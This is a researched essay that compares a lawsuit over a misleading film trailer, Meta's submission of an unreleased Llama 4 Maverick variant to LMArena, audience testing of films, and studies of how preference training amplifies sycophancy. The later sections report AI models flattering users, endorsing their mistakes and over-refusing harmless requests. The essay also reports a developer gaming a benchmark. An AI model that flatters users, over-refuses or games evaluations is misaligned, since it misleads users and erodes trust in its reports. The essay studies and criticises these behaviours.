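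According to Crowell & Moring's *Can Movie Trailers Be False Advertisements?* (2023), Universal argued that the trailer never stated that de Armas would be in the film, and that the First Amendment protected the trailer as a creative work. Universal also argued that the men had lost nothing, because the rental would have cost $3.99 with or without her.

In December 2022 Judge Stephen Wilson let the central claims go ahead. The men had to show that the trailer would probably mislead a significant share of reasonable consumers, and Wilson found this plausible because de Armas was fairly famous and the trailer made her role look significant. On free speech, Wilson accepted that making a trailer takes creativity but wrote that "at its core, a trailer is an advertisement designed to sell a movie". The First Amendment protects advertising only when it is true.

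Loeb & Loeb's *Woulfe v. Universal City Studios LLC* (2023) reports that the claims for false advertising, unfair competition and unjust enrichment survived. The warranty claims failed because they apply to goods, and the two plaintiffs were complaining about the content of a film. A claim under another California consumer law failed because a streaming rental isn't a tangible good. Judge Wilson also refused to consider an order against future trailers because any future harm to the plaintiffs was too speculative.

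Universal did win one point that became expensive for the plaintiffs. California's "anti-SLAPP" law lets defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits over speech on public issues. The law normally doesn't protect advertisers, but it makes an exception for film advertising. A defendant who gets claims dismissed under it can recover legal fees.

The case then failed over Woulfe's second rental of *Yesterday*, this time on Google Play. He said that Google's search results had listed de Armas in the cast, but Legal Reader reports that Wilson treated the injury as "self-inflicted". Law360's *Judge Nixes Ana De Armas Fans' Deceptive Trailer Suit Under Anti-SLAPP Law* (2023) reports that Wilson ruled for Universal under the anti-SLAPP law on 28 August 2023 and did not let the men amend their complaint. That month Wilson also refused to let them represent other viewers. Their lawyers kept demanding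 documents, although the pair could now win at most the $7.98 they had spent on Amazon. Lowering the Bar's *Alleged de Armas Fans Get Nothing in Misleading-Trailer Lawsuit* puts the fees they owed Universal at $126,705.

The two sides settled in April 2024. The A.V. Club's *Ana de Armas fans achieve potential Pyrrhic victory in Yesterday trailer suit* says the settlement left the men responsible for the fees. But the terms are secret, and Universal may have waived the fees in exchange for ending the case.

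No trial decided whether the trailer had deceived anyone. The 2022 ruling came from a single trial judge, so lawyers can cite it but it doesn't bind other courts. Brooklyn Law School sees it as an opportunity for other disappointed viewers, though each has only about four dollars to gain, which discourages suing unless a court lets thousands of them sue together.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

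On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a model with a 100-point lead should beat its opponent about 64 per cent of the time. Maverick's score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

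Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick in its announcement. The version people could download was different. LMArena ranked that version 32nd, according to Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoji. LMArena can adjust its rankings statistically for style, and with that adjustment the experimental version dropped from second to fifth. Style therefore explains only a small part of the gap to 32nd place, unless the adjustment misses things such as a warm or enthusiastic tone. A journalist who read a sample of the contests for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters repeatedly chose wordy and often wrong answers, but did not say how often this happened.

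A Meta spokesperson told The Verge (*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*) that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was "a chat optimized version" that also performed well on LMArena. Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch. The company also denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions in other tests, and blamed reports of uneven quality on technical problems it still had to fix.

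LMArena responded within three days, saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the contests, promised to add the downloadable version to the rankings and changed its rules, which hadn't explicitly forbidden what Meta did. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had correctly labelled the model as experimental, but hadn't pointed out that its results didn't apply to the downloadable version.

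Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter on leaving the company. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had little to do with the project and was leaving on bad terms, but the admission fits what outsiders had already found.

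### The wrong item

The developer Simon Willison told The Verge that Maverick's score was "completely worthless to me", because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." Woulfe and Rosza had much the same complaint about de Armas, since what they got also differed from what they had judged.

A larger test wouldn't have helped, because a larger sample reduces only sampling error. LMArena's voters may have recorded their preferences accurately, but ten times as many votes would just have given a more precise score for the wrong model.

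De Armas's scenes were part of *Yesterday* when the trailer was made, and the trailer stopped matching the film when the filmmakers cut them. Meta instead tuned a separate version for conversation and sent that one to be judged. Meta was more open, since its announcement mentioned the experimental version, but it was also making a stronger claim. People know that a trailer shows a film at its best, whereas a place in a public ranking looks like an independent measurement, so readers have less reason to be skeptical.

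Viewers can spot a misleading film trailer more easily than users can spot a chatbot that differs from the one advertised. Anyone who watches *Yesterday* to the end knows that de Armas isn't in it. A person who downloads Maverick may notice that the emoji are gone, but can't tell from a few conversations whether the model should rank second or 32nd. Ranking it takes thousands of votes, which LMArena could collect because Meta had published the model for anyone to run. When a company offers a model only through its own website, outsiders have to rely much more on its word that the version they tested is the one the public gets.

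The remedy is simple in principle. A studio can re-cut its trailer after it re-cuts the film, and a ranking site can score only the version that people can use. Meta's decision to hold back the version that voters preferred is harder to explain. The makers of *Yesterday* had a good reason to drop de Armas, since audiences who saw the whole film liked it less with her in it, but Meta's statement to The Verge gave no reason for its decision.

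## How well audience tests predict a film's success

People who defend audience testing tend to treat three claims as one: that tests predict how much money a film will earn, that re-cutting a film after a test increases its earnings, and that re-cutting makes films better. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a test could predict earnings perfectly without anyone knowing how to increase them, and a re-cut could make a film more popular but worse.

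### Forecasting the opening weekend

The best-known forecasts come from tracking, the surveys that ask people about films weeks before they open. *The Inexact Science of Box Office Projections* (Ugwu, 2024) traces the practice of turning the answers into dollar figures to Coca-Cola, which bought Columbia Pictures in 1982 and was used to counting units sold. Kevin Goetz told Ugwu that Coca-Cola pushed National Research Group (NRG) to give an estimate for each film, which began "what is essentially a parlor game of predictions".

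A tracking company asks whether people have heard of a film, how interested they are, and where it ranks among the other films they might see. It then looks up similar past films and uses the best and worst performers to set the range for the forecast. The forecaster judges where in that range the new film belongs, based on factors such as a popular star.

Jon Penn, whose firm ran the tracking service Reel Pulse, said its estimates came within 15 per cent of the actual gross 75 per cent of the time, according to The Baylor Lariat (2013). So even by the seller's account, a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than 15 per cent. Marich (2014), in *Tracking Data Crisis Intensifies*, says the trade expects errors of at most 20 per cent. The table shows five misses near or above 20 per cent, taken from Ugwu, Marich and TheWrap's *Box-Office Blindsides*.

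| Film | Forecast opening, $ million | Actual opening, $ million | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sex and the City 2* (2010) | 60 | 36.8 | −39% |
| *Shrek Forever After* (2010) | 90 | 70.8 | −21% |
| *The Giver* (2014) | 20 | 12.3 | −38.5% |
| *Furiosa* (2024) | 40 | 32 | −20% |
| *Twisters* (2024) | 45–50 | 81 | +62% to +80% |

Journalists picked these films because the forecasts were wrong, so the table can't show how often forecasts miss. The misses in it come from more than one period, and there were earlier ones. In 2000 NRG predicted that *The Patriot* would beat *The Perfect Storm*, which earned almost twice as much. In the summer of 2003 *Spy Kids 3-D* did far better than predicted and *Charlie's Angels: Full Throttle* did far worse. The Los Angeles Times considered forecasts particularly unreliable for films aimed at children and teenagers.

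Goetz blames the *Twisters* miss on people who see only two or three films a year, whom surveys don't capture. Surveying a larger number of regular filmgoers wouldn't help. David Herrin of the tracking company The Quorum thinks some forecasters of *Furiosa* were too impressed by the previous film in the series and played down clear signs of weak demand. For that film, the survey may have been better than the forecast.

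NRG's co-founder Catherine Paura answered critics by saying that market research was never intended to forecast the future. The firm had started forecasting "by default", because clients wanted predictions like those pollsters make about elections. This is a reasonable defence, since the main purpose of tracking is to show a studio whether its advertising is working. But that purpose also makes the forecasts hard to judge. Ugwu reports that a studio may spend more on a film that is tracking well and less on one that isn't, and a cinema may give a promising film six screens instead of two. A favourable forecast therefore helps to bring about a good opening, so forecasts would match results to some extent even if the survey answers were worthless.

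### The accusations against National Research Group

Some critics accused NRG of dishonesty as well as error. According to *Gallup Goes to Hollywood*, the Wall Street Journal reported that NRG staff had sometimes posed as test audiences and made up numbers. Joseph Farrell, the firm's other founder, denied it. The polling company Gallup then began competing with NRG, which studios were paying $25 million a year.

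The Los Angeles Times article *Influential Movie Market Researcher Quits His Post* (2002) describes accusations that Farrell doctored figures and manipulated demographic information to please clients. He steadfastly denied these too, and the studio executive Tom Sherak, who had known him for more than 20 years, called them "absolutely ridiculous". Outsiders had little chance of settling the matter because, according to Marketing Movies, tracking results are supposed to be confidential to the distributor.

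Farrell said that if he guessed too low, "no one really screams at you", but if a film took less than he had forecast, clients had "a real gripe". That gives forecasters a reason to aim low, even if they make nothing up. Studios also talk forecasts down in public. In the Los Angeles Times piece *‘Star Trek’ and the real art of movie marketing* (2009), a columnist who published predictions complains that studios were "relentless" in trying to lower them so that a modest opening would look like a triumph. A headline that a film "beat expectations" is therefore weak evidence about the audience.

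Sid Ganis, a former marketing chief at Paramount, said studio executives knew that NRG "might be doing a bit of a sell job" and adjusted its findings accordingly. The executives may have adjusted the findings well, but the number the studio used then partly reflected their own judgment.

### What people say about a trailer and what they pay to see

Several studies have compared people's responses to trailers with how much the films earned. Barnett and Cerf, in *A Ticket for Your Thoughts*, gave 122 people free admission to a cinema in Northbrook, Illinois, and surprised them afterwards with questions about the trailers. Fifty-eight of them had worn caps that recorded their brain activity. For 13 trailers, the researchers calculated the correlation between each measure and the film's average weekly ticket sales, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The ranges in the last column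 are approximate 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the published correlations.

| Measure | Correlation with sales | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of viewers' brain activity | 0.68 | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| Share of viewers who remembered the trailer | 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| How much viewers enjoyed the trailer | 0.43 | −0.16 to 0.79 |
| How much viewers would pay to see the film | 0.02 | −0.54 to 0.56 |

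With only 13 trailers, the ranges overlap too much for the study to establish which measure is best. Enjoyment could be a useless predictor or a very good one. Viewers also rated only the trailers they remembered, so the ratings left out many indifferent viewers. Six of the 13 films belonged to established franchises, which makes the memory results harder to interpret. People may remember an *X-Men* trailer because they already like *X-Men*, and they would buy tickets for the same reason.

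Maarten Boksem and Ale Smidts ran a similar study with 32 students in the Netherlands. Each watched 18 trailers, rated the films, said how much they would pay for the DVDs and then ranked the DVDs. Boksem reports in an article for Rotterdam School of Management (2015) that the students' stated preferences strongly predicted their own choices but not the American box office. A fast brain rhythm called gamma did predict the box office. However, the films had come out years earlier, so this was not a forecast, and Boksem warned that the sample was small.

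A larger analysis in 2024 pooled five datasets covering 188 people and 161 trailers. Powell, in *Can Brain Waves Predict Box Office Movie Success?*, reports that gamma was the only brain measure that consistently predicted box office takings, and that it predicted them better than what viewers said they liked. This is the best evidence of the three studies, but it isn't an independent check on the other two. Eijlers, whose doctoral dissertation describes an earlier version of the analysis, planned to include data from both. Three of the datasets also left out the biggest hits, to avoid trailers that students already knew.

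What people do without being asked seems to be more informative than what they tell interviewers. In *Pre-release Internet Buzz*, Craig, Greene and Versaci predicted opening takings from a film's budget and whether it was a sequel. Adding measures of online discussion more than doubled the share of the variation they could explain. UNSW BusinessThink's *How pre-release consumer buzz drives box office performance* describes a study of 330 films in which 10 per cent more talk on social media before release went with an opening about 2.3 per cent higher. Watching trailers on YouTube had less than half that effect. Posting about a film takes more effort than saying yes to an interviewer.

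Analysts use exit polls of moviegoers to predict a film's earnings in the weeks after it opens. Steven Spielberg's *Disclosure Day* opened above expectations with $44 million in North America, but The Ankler considered its B grade from the exit-poll service CinemaScore a bad sign. One analyst thought the film needed to earn three times its opening weekend in total and doubted that it would. Ignoring weekdays, each weekend would have to bring in two-thirds as much as the one before. The reasoning is sensible, but it relies on an analyst's rule of thumb rather than a measured relationship.

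### Critics whose praise is a bad sign

An average score treats all praise as equally informative, but praise from film critics, at least, appears not to be. UC Davis' *Can Movie Reviews Predict Box Office Success?* describes how the university's Pantelis Loupos and colleagues identified critics whose praise before a film's release was a sign that it would flop. Some critics' complaints were likewise a sign of success. The idea came from retail research that had found customers who tended to buy new products that later failed.

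Researchers collected 28,884 early reviews of 448 films released from 2015 to 2019. They counted a film as a success if its opening weekend brought in more than half its production budget, and 45 per cent of the films met that standard. They sorted the critics into four groups by the share of films each had praised that went on to flop. Among 286 films from 2015 to 2017, each extra positive review from the critics with the best record was associated with 80 per cent higher odds of success, while each extra positive review from those with the worst record was associated with 37 per cent lower odds.

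Those figures are partly circular, because the researchers used the same films to sort the critics and to measure the effect. The 162 films from 2018 and 2019 are a better test. Since 56 per cent of these films succeeded, guessing would score about 0.56 on the team's accuracy measure. A model that counted all praise equally also scored 0.56. A model that separated the four groups scored 0.70, a useful improvement if the team sorted the critics using only the earlier films.

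The critics with bad records may still have good judgement. Someone who loves slow dramas will praise many films that never earn half their budget in one weekend, so the praise may just reflect what kind of film it is. Similarly, if 70 per cent of a test audience gives a film one of the top two ratings, the forecast may depend on who those viewers are. A research firm could find out only by following the same viewers over many films.

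### MOVIEMOD

Eliashberg, Jonker and Sawhney (2000), in *MOVIEMOD*, present a forecasting model that comes much closer to a test screening, because its data come from people who have watched the whole film. It needs no sales figures. The researchers collect what they need in a three-hour "consumer clinic":

1. Participants answer questions about how often they go to the cinema and how they talk about films.
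2. They look at advertising for the film and say whether they would consider seeing it.
3. They watch the film.
4. They rate it and say what they would tell other people.

The model then divides the whole population into six states. Everyone starts undecided. Advertising and conversation turn some people into considerers, who are open to seeing the film, and others into rejecters. Considerers who see it can become positive spreaders, who recommend it, or negative spreaders, who warn people off. People who no longer play any part are inactive.

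The model is a Markov chain because people move between states each week with certain probabilities. It is "interactive" because those probabilities depend on how many people are in each state. Suppose every positive spreader talks to two people a week. If 1 per cent of the population is spreading praise, about 2 per cent of undecided people will hear some that week. If that share of spreaders rises to 5 per cent, about 10 per cent will. A film that people enjoy can therefore build an audience after its advertising stops.

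The model's probabilities come from the answers people give at the clinic. In an example with invented figures, people say they talk about a film for an average of 3.075 weeks, so spreaders in the model stop talking about it at a rate of 1/3.075, or about 0.33, per week. The model then calculates, week by week, how many people have heard of the film, how many intend to see it and how many go. A distributor can change the amount of advertising and run the model again.

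In the Dutch trial, people's answers about their habits were not very consistent. Answers to different questions about the same habit had an average correlation of only 0.273, so someone who seemed talkative on one question was only slightly more likely to seem talkative on another.

To check whether the participants resembled the national population, the researchers asked which of about 30 recent films they had seen and compared the share who had seen each film with its national attendance. The fit, measured by R², was 0.938 in the United States and 0.768 in the Netherlands, where 1 would mean that the sample's attendance accounted for all the differences in national attendance between films. These strong fits show that the participants had seen roughly the same films as the general public, but not that they would react to a new film in the same way.

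Knowledge at Wharton reports the results of two trials. In one, 140 people at an American university took part in a clinic for *Groundhog Day* in 1993. The model forecast takings of $69.4 million, and the film took $70.8 million. The studio didn't cooperate, so the researchers presumably showed the film after its release.

The 1997 Rotterdam trial was more demanding because the distributor acted on the forecast. The model predicted 13,170 admissions in the Netherlands for the thriller *Shadow Conspiracy*. The disappointed distributor asked what more promotion would do, so the researchers simulated extra advertising, magazine articles, television commercials and trailers. The plan they chose raised the forecast by 47 per cent, to 19,352 admissions. The distributor followed it and sold 18,612 tickets, so the forecast was about 4 per cent too high. The usual Dutch method, which relied on American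 takings, would have been off by 60 per cent.

Two accurate forecasts are encouraging but prove little. A model that came within 5 per cent only half the time would have a one-in-four chance of doing so in both trials, and one that did so just 23 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance. The model's creators ran both trials themselves. When Knowledge at Wharton wrote about the model, the Dutch cinema company Pathé had begun to use it, but no Hollywood studio had.

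### The missing comparison with the uncut film

The gain of almost 50 per cent is much less certain than the forecast of 19,352, because the distributor never carried out the old plan and its sales could only be forecast. If the old plan would really have sold 17,000 tickets, the new one added less than 10 per cent. The distributor also changed only the marketing, so even a proven gain would not be evidence for re-cutting the film.

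Evidence that re-cutting raises takings has the same gap. Studios release only one version, so they never learn what the old version would have taken in the same cinemas on the same dates. Ganis cited *Fatal Attraction* and the Adam Sandler comedy *Big Daddy*, whose makers added a party at a Hooters restaurant after viewers disliked a sentimental ending. "Both movies were big hits," he said, and without research "we would only have been guessing", but they might also have been big hits with the old endings.

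Comparing re-cut films with untouched ones wouldn't solve the problem. Studios work hardest on films that test badly, so re-cut films might earn less on average even if every re-cut helped. Untouched films are also scarce, because Goetz almost always recommends changes.

A researcher with the test scores could at least compare films that started from the same low score and went through different amounts of re-cutting. However, the studios and research firms own the scores, and the public mostly hears about the ones that make a good story. If re-cutting had no effect on takings, but half of all re-cut films did better than their studios had feared, a thousand re-cuts would still produce 500 apparent rescues. People tell stories of such rescues more often than that of *Little Shop of Horrors*, which did only fairly well in cinemas despite its happier ending.

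The experiment wouldn't be difficult. A streaming service could A/B test two cuts of a film and count how many subscribers finish or recommend each one.

### Could three in four films make money?

The conventional view is that one mainstream film in four is profitable. Goetz's boldest claim, as Marich reports it, is that three in four could be if the industry paid more attention to the audience. The one-in-four figure is plausible, since UNSW BusinessThink reports that about seven films in ten fail to break even. But most widely released studio films already go through test screenings. If only one film in four makes money even with that testing, more testing is unlikely to triple that share.

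Goetz mostly means testing the concept before anyone makes the film, and spending only what the likely audience can repay, as his book with Bob Levin recommends. This is a better argument, because a film can become profitable by costing less. If a studio could forecast a film's revenue at that stage as accurately as Penn says tracking forecasts an opening, and never spent more than 85 per cent of the forecast, only about one film in eight would lose money. That is even better than Goetz promises, though it assumes that forecasts are too high as often as too low.

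Forecasting a film's success before production is difficult. Tracking can be badly wrong even though it takes place a few weeks before release, when the film is finished and the advertising has begun. A concept test gives people less to judge because the film doesn't exist yet. Goetz and Levin give examples of "movies-for-nobody", including *Pushing Tin*, a comedy-drama about air traffic controllers, and *The Big Year*, a film about birdwatching, but such films are easy to pick out after they have failed. A fair test would need pre-production concept scores for every film the firm had examined, including any hits that scored badly.

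Films also compete with each other, which is why tracking surveys ask people to rank them. If every studio made its films more appealing, some of the gains would come from other studios' revenue. Most of the improvement from one in four to three in four would probably have to come from smaller budgets.

### Whether re-cutting makes films better

Test scores measure how much an audience likes a film, so they can't show whether re-cutting it made it better. Box-office revenue can't show this either. In an Emerson College study of 1,100 films from 2015 to 2017, described in Digital Cinema Report, films with positive reviews earned an average of $23 million more on their opening weekend than films with negative ones. Critics and ticket buyers evidently agree to some extent, but critics' influence was only moderate, according to the study, and good films may also get more advertising and screens.

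The remaining evidence is mostly testimony from filmmakers, who disagree. The co-creator of *Child's Play* thought test audiences had improved the films, while Glenn Close thought they had spoiled her character. They may disagree partly because they were judging different kinds of changes. Restoring a scene so that viewers can follow the plot helps a film do what its director intended, while replacing a tragic ending with a happy one changes that intention.

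Critics could judge both versions of a film without knowing which one the studio had released. They would probably agree fairly often about whether a re-cut had cleared up a confusing plot, but less often about whether the leads in *Little Shop of Horrors* should die.

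## Why optimising for approval can lower the quality of AI answers

Preference training uses a formula to change how likely a model is to give each possible answer, so researchers can calculate how a slight bias in the people judging the answers affects the model.

### From paired answers to a trained model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. The AI could agree, or it could explain that muscle can't turn into fat.

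Raters choose between many pairs like this, and from their choices a reward model learns to give every answer a score, *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use for this, links the scores to the choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If raters choose A 60 per cent of the time, the gap between the scores must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 points to every score would not change how often each answer wins.

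The developer then trains the model to give answers with high scores, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the ideal solution would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward model had scored it wrongly. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer this probability:

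new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so in their paper a large β means strong optimisation.)

### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

Suppose half of the original model's answers to the muscle question agree with the user and half correct the mistake. Raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time, so every agreeing answer scores 0.405 more than every correcting one. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.405), or 1.5, so agreement rises from 50 to 60 per cent. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by exp(4.05), or about 58, so agreement rises to 98 per cent.

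The table repeats the calculation for other preferences. The last three columns give the share of answers that agree with the user after training.

| Raters who prefer agreement | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 52% | 0.080 | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 40% | 31% | 2% |

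A 52 per cent preference at a test screening with 300 viewers is within the margin of error of nearly 6 points, so a sensible studio would treat it as a tie and leave the film alone. An AI developer with 100,000 comparisons of this kind has a margin of about 0.3 points, so the reward model can learn the preference, and strong training amplifies it to 69 per cent.

A studio can also act on a 60 per cent preference as if it were unanimous, since a film has only one ending and the other 40 per cent of viewers see it too. But that decision affects one scene in one film, while preference training can make a model follow a similar majority preference on every question where the user is mistaken.

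The result also depends on where the model starts. If only 5 per cent of the original answers agreed with the user, the same preference at β = 0.1 would raise agreement to 75 per cent. If only one in a thousand agreed, agreement would rise to only about 5 per cent. A model that almost never gets a fact wrong is therefore fairly safe from this effect, at least on that fact. Real training only approximates the ideal solution the formula describes, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to what a particular chatbot will do.

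### Earlier work on over-optimisation

Researchers knew that strong optimisation could backfire before they had this explanation for flattery. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the reward typically keeps rising throughout training, while the quality of the answers improves at first and then declines. Lambert considers this unavoidable because the reward comes from a learned model that is at best correlated with what users want.

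Lambert's clearest example is a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues. They split a set of human comparisons in two and trained one reward model on each half. They trained a chatbot against the first reward model and used the second to check its progress. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Both reward models had learned from the same kind of data, so the extra reward probably came from quirks of the first one.

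The muscle example involves a different fault, which is the raters' own bias. The raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicts this perfectly accurately. A better reward model would have fewer quirks to exploit, but it would still reproduce the raters' bias.

The behaviour that training exaggerates depends on what the developer rewards. In 2023, users complained that some chatbots refused harmless requests because they had had "too much RLHF". When a user asked one chatbot how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), it declined to help harm "any living being". Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method alone, because the developers' guidelines for the training data had set the balance between caution and helpfulness.

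### When training increases agreement

In the worked example all agreeing answers are equally good. Shapira and colleagues prove what happens when they aren't. Let *g* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and 0 for one that doesn't. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

Cov(*g*, exp(reward/β)) / *Z*

where the covariance is calculated over the original model's answers. In words, training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average value of exp(reward/β).

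When optimisation is weak, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When it is strong, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter most, which can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while nine out of ten corrections score 0 and the tenth is worded so well that it scores 2. With weak optimisation (β = 1), agreement rises from 50 to 62 per cent. With strong optimisation (β = 0.1), it falls below 0.1 per cent, because training strongly favours the well-worded corrections. Strong optimisation therefore doesn't have to produce flattery, provided the original model sometimes corrects people in a way they like.

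A second set of theorems links the reward to the raters' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it over a correction are positive. If they don't fit, the bias towards agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. A majority preference for agreement isn't enough, because a few agreeing answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that win narrowly. Suppose 95 per cent of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent are so grovelling that they lose 9,999 times out of 10,000. Raters choose agreement in 57 per cent of comparisons, yet its average reward is lower than that of corrections.

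This exception offers less protection than it seems to. Extremely gentle training would reduce agreement a little, but agreement rises to 59 per cent at β = 1 and to 98 per cent at β = 0.1. Training removes the grovelling answers and keeps the polite ones that repeat the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took questions from factual tests and added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

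The team next drew several answers to each prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured it and fell on the others. This result almost follows from the arithmetic, but it confirms that a reward gap measured on one model's answers predicts how selecting by score will change another model's answers.

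The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user, so they may have sounded more encouraging, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models, trained on data that outsiders can't see.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias arises because raters who share a user's misconception tend to choose the answer that repeats it. The bias should therefore be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They didn't test this. If they are right, feedback from ordinary users, such as ChatGPT's thumbs up, would be especially prone to the bias, because those users always rate replies to their own questions.

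### Training a model to be warm

A model can become less accurate even if nobody trains it on approval, because it acquires a manner that people tend to like. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed this with five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Nature published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, then tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

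The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was larger when the user was sad or mistaken:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
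| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The 10-to-30-point increase in error rates given in the paper's abstract is well above the overall average, so it can only apply to the harder conditions.

Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the extra errors. Warm models gave shorter replies, but allowing for length only reduced the effect to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the training process itself didn't cause the extra errors. Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

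The rewriting is the weakest step, because GPT-4o may have softened some facts along with the tone, and the models would then have learned from slightly worse answers. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. But a few softened facts wouldn't easily explain why the models' answers worsened more when users were sad.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who relied on offline tests like these could have released any of the larger warm models without noticing a problem, and users would presumably have found them pleasant.

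### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, which usually has no answer key. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48 per cent more often than human advisers, whose rate was 39 per cent. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

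The human rate on those posts was zero only because the researchers had picked posts with that verdict. A second group of people would surely have sided with some of the writers. The team reports that the result also holds when the models are compared with paid crowdworkers, which is a fairer comparison. The rates also leave out every reply that took no clear side. On general advice, the typical model's rate is based on about 885 of its replies to 3,027 questions.

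The more important part of the paper is three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either said they were right or said they were wrong. One also varied how friendly the reply sounded. In the other, half the participants were told that the reply came from a person. In the third experiment, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

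The table shows how much the sycophantic reply changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

| Outcome | Friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | Person or AI as adviser (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
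| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Neither the friendly tone nor the supposed author significantly affected the first two outcomes. People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of messages after the critical reply and in 50 per cent after the sycophantic one.

The live chat gives a rough idea of how strong the raters' bias might be. The published confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59 per cent of the time. In the worked example, strong optimisation turned almost exactly the same preference into near-total agreement.

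However, the critical chatbot was harsh. Its instructions, given in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it is unsurprising that people preferred the other chatbot. The researchers had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and they say that participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. The experiment therefore can't show how strong the preference would be if the alternative were a tactful reply that gave both sides.

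Harm from flattery is also harder to establish in the live chat than in the imagined disputes. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side of each, so some participants may have been in the right, in which case the chatbot that prompted more apologies would have misled them.

### What approval gets right

The same strong optimisation that can make a model worse can also improve it when raters prefer the truth, as they often do. In the bottom row of the first table, raters prefer the correction 60 per cent of the time, and the optimised model corrects the user in 98 per cent of its answers. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the reward favoured corrections on most prompts, and on those prompts stronger selection made the answers more accurate. Lambert adds that training on preferences alone improves mathematical reasoning and coding.

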